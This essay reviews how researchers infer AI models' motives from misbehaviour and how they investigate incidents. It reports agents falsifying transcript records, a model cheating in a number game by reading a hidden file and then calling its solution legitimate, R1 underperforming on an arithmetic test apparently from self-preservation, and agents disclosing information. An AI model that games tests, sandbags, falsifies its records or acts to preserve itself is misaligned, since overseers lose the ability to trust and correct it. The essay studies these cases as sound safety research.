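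Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and report several limits to their findings. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Many transcripts had small gaps, and about 7% contained some records that the agents had falsified. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

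The finding therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did, without edits to the main model's situation. In the method of *Model Incrimination*, it is a well-supported hypothesis that has not reached the second step. The two motives predict different behaviour. Agents that already had the answers would have had no reason to steal them, but might still have wanted to know how the scorer worked. Testing this would require access to the main model.

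### Objections to inferring aims from edits

Environment edits often change more than researchers intend. Aditya and Gerson had Kimi K2 Thinking guess a secret number from hints that were right only 70% of the time. In 76.8% of runs, the model cheated by finding and reading the file that contained the number. To see whether the pressure of a serious evaluation was responsible, they presented the task as a casual game, and cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model's reasoning showed that the casual version also led it to treat the task more often as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating, so the fall of about 20 points probably combines two opposite effects.

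An edit can also fail to change what it was meant to change. In the arithmetic test, the researchers first added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, and its reasoning often mentioned the sentence but gave more weight to the document about the consequences. Someone who looked only at the rate might have attributed the remaining underperformance to self-preservation.

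The usual reply is to target the same factor with several different edits and read the reasoning after each one. If edits with different side effects all move the behaviour in the same direction, the side effects are less likely to explain the result. This seems right, but it depends on readable reasoning, which future models may not produce. The method also does not always give a clear answer. Aditya and Gerson edited a story about people displaced by building projects. Adding a general statement that the operations were lawful lowered disclosure from 62% to 33%, while a more specific legal statement lowered it only to 46%. They could not fully explain why the general statement had the larger effect.

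A deeper objection is that a model may have no stable motive to find. After Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in the number game, the researchers asked whether its solution was legitimate, and it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When they showed it the same kind of run as somebody else's work, it never said yes. Small differences early in a run also affected how often cheating occurred. On the same task, continuing from one opening paragraph led to cheating in 65.3% of runs, and continuing from another led to cheating in 37.7%.

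*If we had a misalignment warning shot* accepts that one part of a model might produce an action while another represents disapproval of it. In a reply close to Dennett's intentional stance, it defines a motive as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different situations, whether or not the model has anything like a human wish. On this definition, "avoids effort" is a good candidate for a motive of Kimi K2 Thinking, because it predicted how the behaviour would change with the number of errors. A preference that appears only after a certain opening paragraph is a poor candidate. The first-person and third-person answers then show that the model's judgement of an action depends on whose action it is. Investigators can use that regularity, but the answers do not show what the model was aiming at when it cheated.

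Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. They say that work attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what it was testing. Much of the evidence here supports their caution. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of apparently sinister behaviour that had more innocent explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to be hiding unfavourable search results about its developer, but it had taken them for an attempt at manipulation, which it had learned in training to ignore.

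The experiments address the complaint about anecdotes better than the complaint about theory. Rates over many runs, harmless controls and predictions that could have failed provide better evidence than a single striking transcript, and they have cleared models of bad motives more often than they have confirmed such motives. But researchers still decide which factors to call motives largely by reading a model's reasoning as they would read a person's. The comparison between Kimi's workflow sentence and R1's note shows how much that decision depends on the reading.

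### What internal evidence could add

Evidence from inside the network might reduce this dependence on the model's own words, but results so far are discouraging for tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents a transcript and asked them whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Agents that could also use one of three tools for describing what a network's activations represent predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools' descriptions usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were both already visible, but almost never identified the first as a cause of the second.

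The behaviours in that test were mostly simple, and more elaborate ones such as deliberate deception may have clearer representations. Developers also tend to use these tools for a different purpose, to find out what a model believed. That can matter in itself, for example if activations suggest that a model regarded its own clean-up of some files as concealment. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about belief often imply something about causes. The claim that a model thought a shortcut was permitted is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut otherwise, and reading activations provides limited evidence for that. Google DeepMind's team is more hopeful about using internal methods to gather evidence about a single incident, though it considers them weak at giving complete or precise explanations.

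Changing activations could add more than reading them, as the experiments on planned rhymes showed, and could also test the distinction between motivating and enabling factors. If the workflow sentence only enables Kimi to act, removing it should leave the internal representation of Kimi's objection to the surveillance about as strong and weaken only the step from objection to disclosure. If the objection also weakens, the sentence is contributing to the motive. Researchers would first have to find such a representation and show, by strengthening and suppressing it, that it affects how often Kimi discloses. Otherwise they might be measuring something like the invented agent's log entry, which records the harm but has no effect on the warning.
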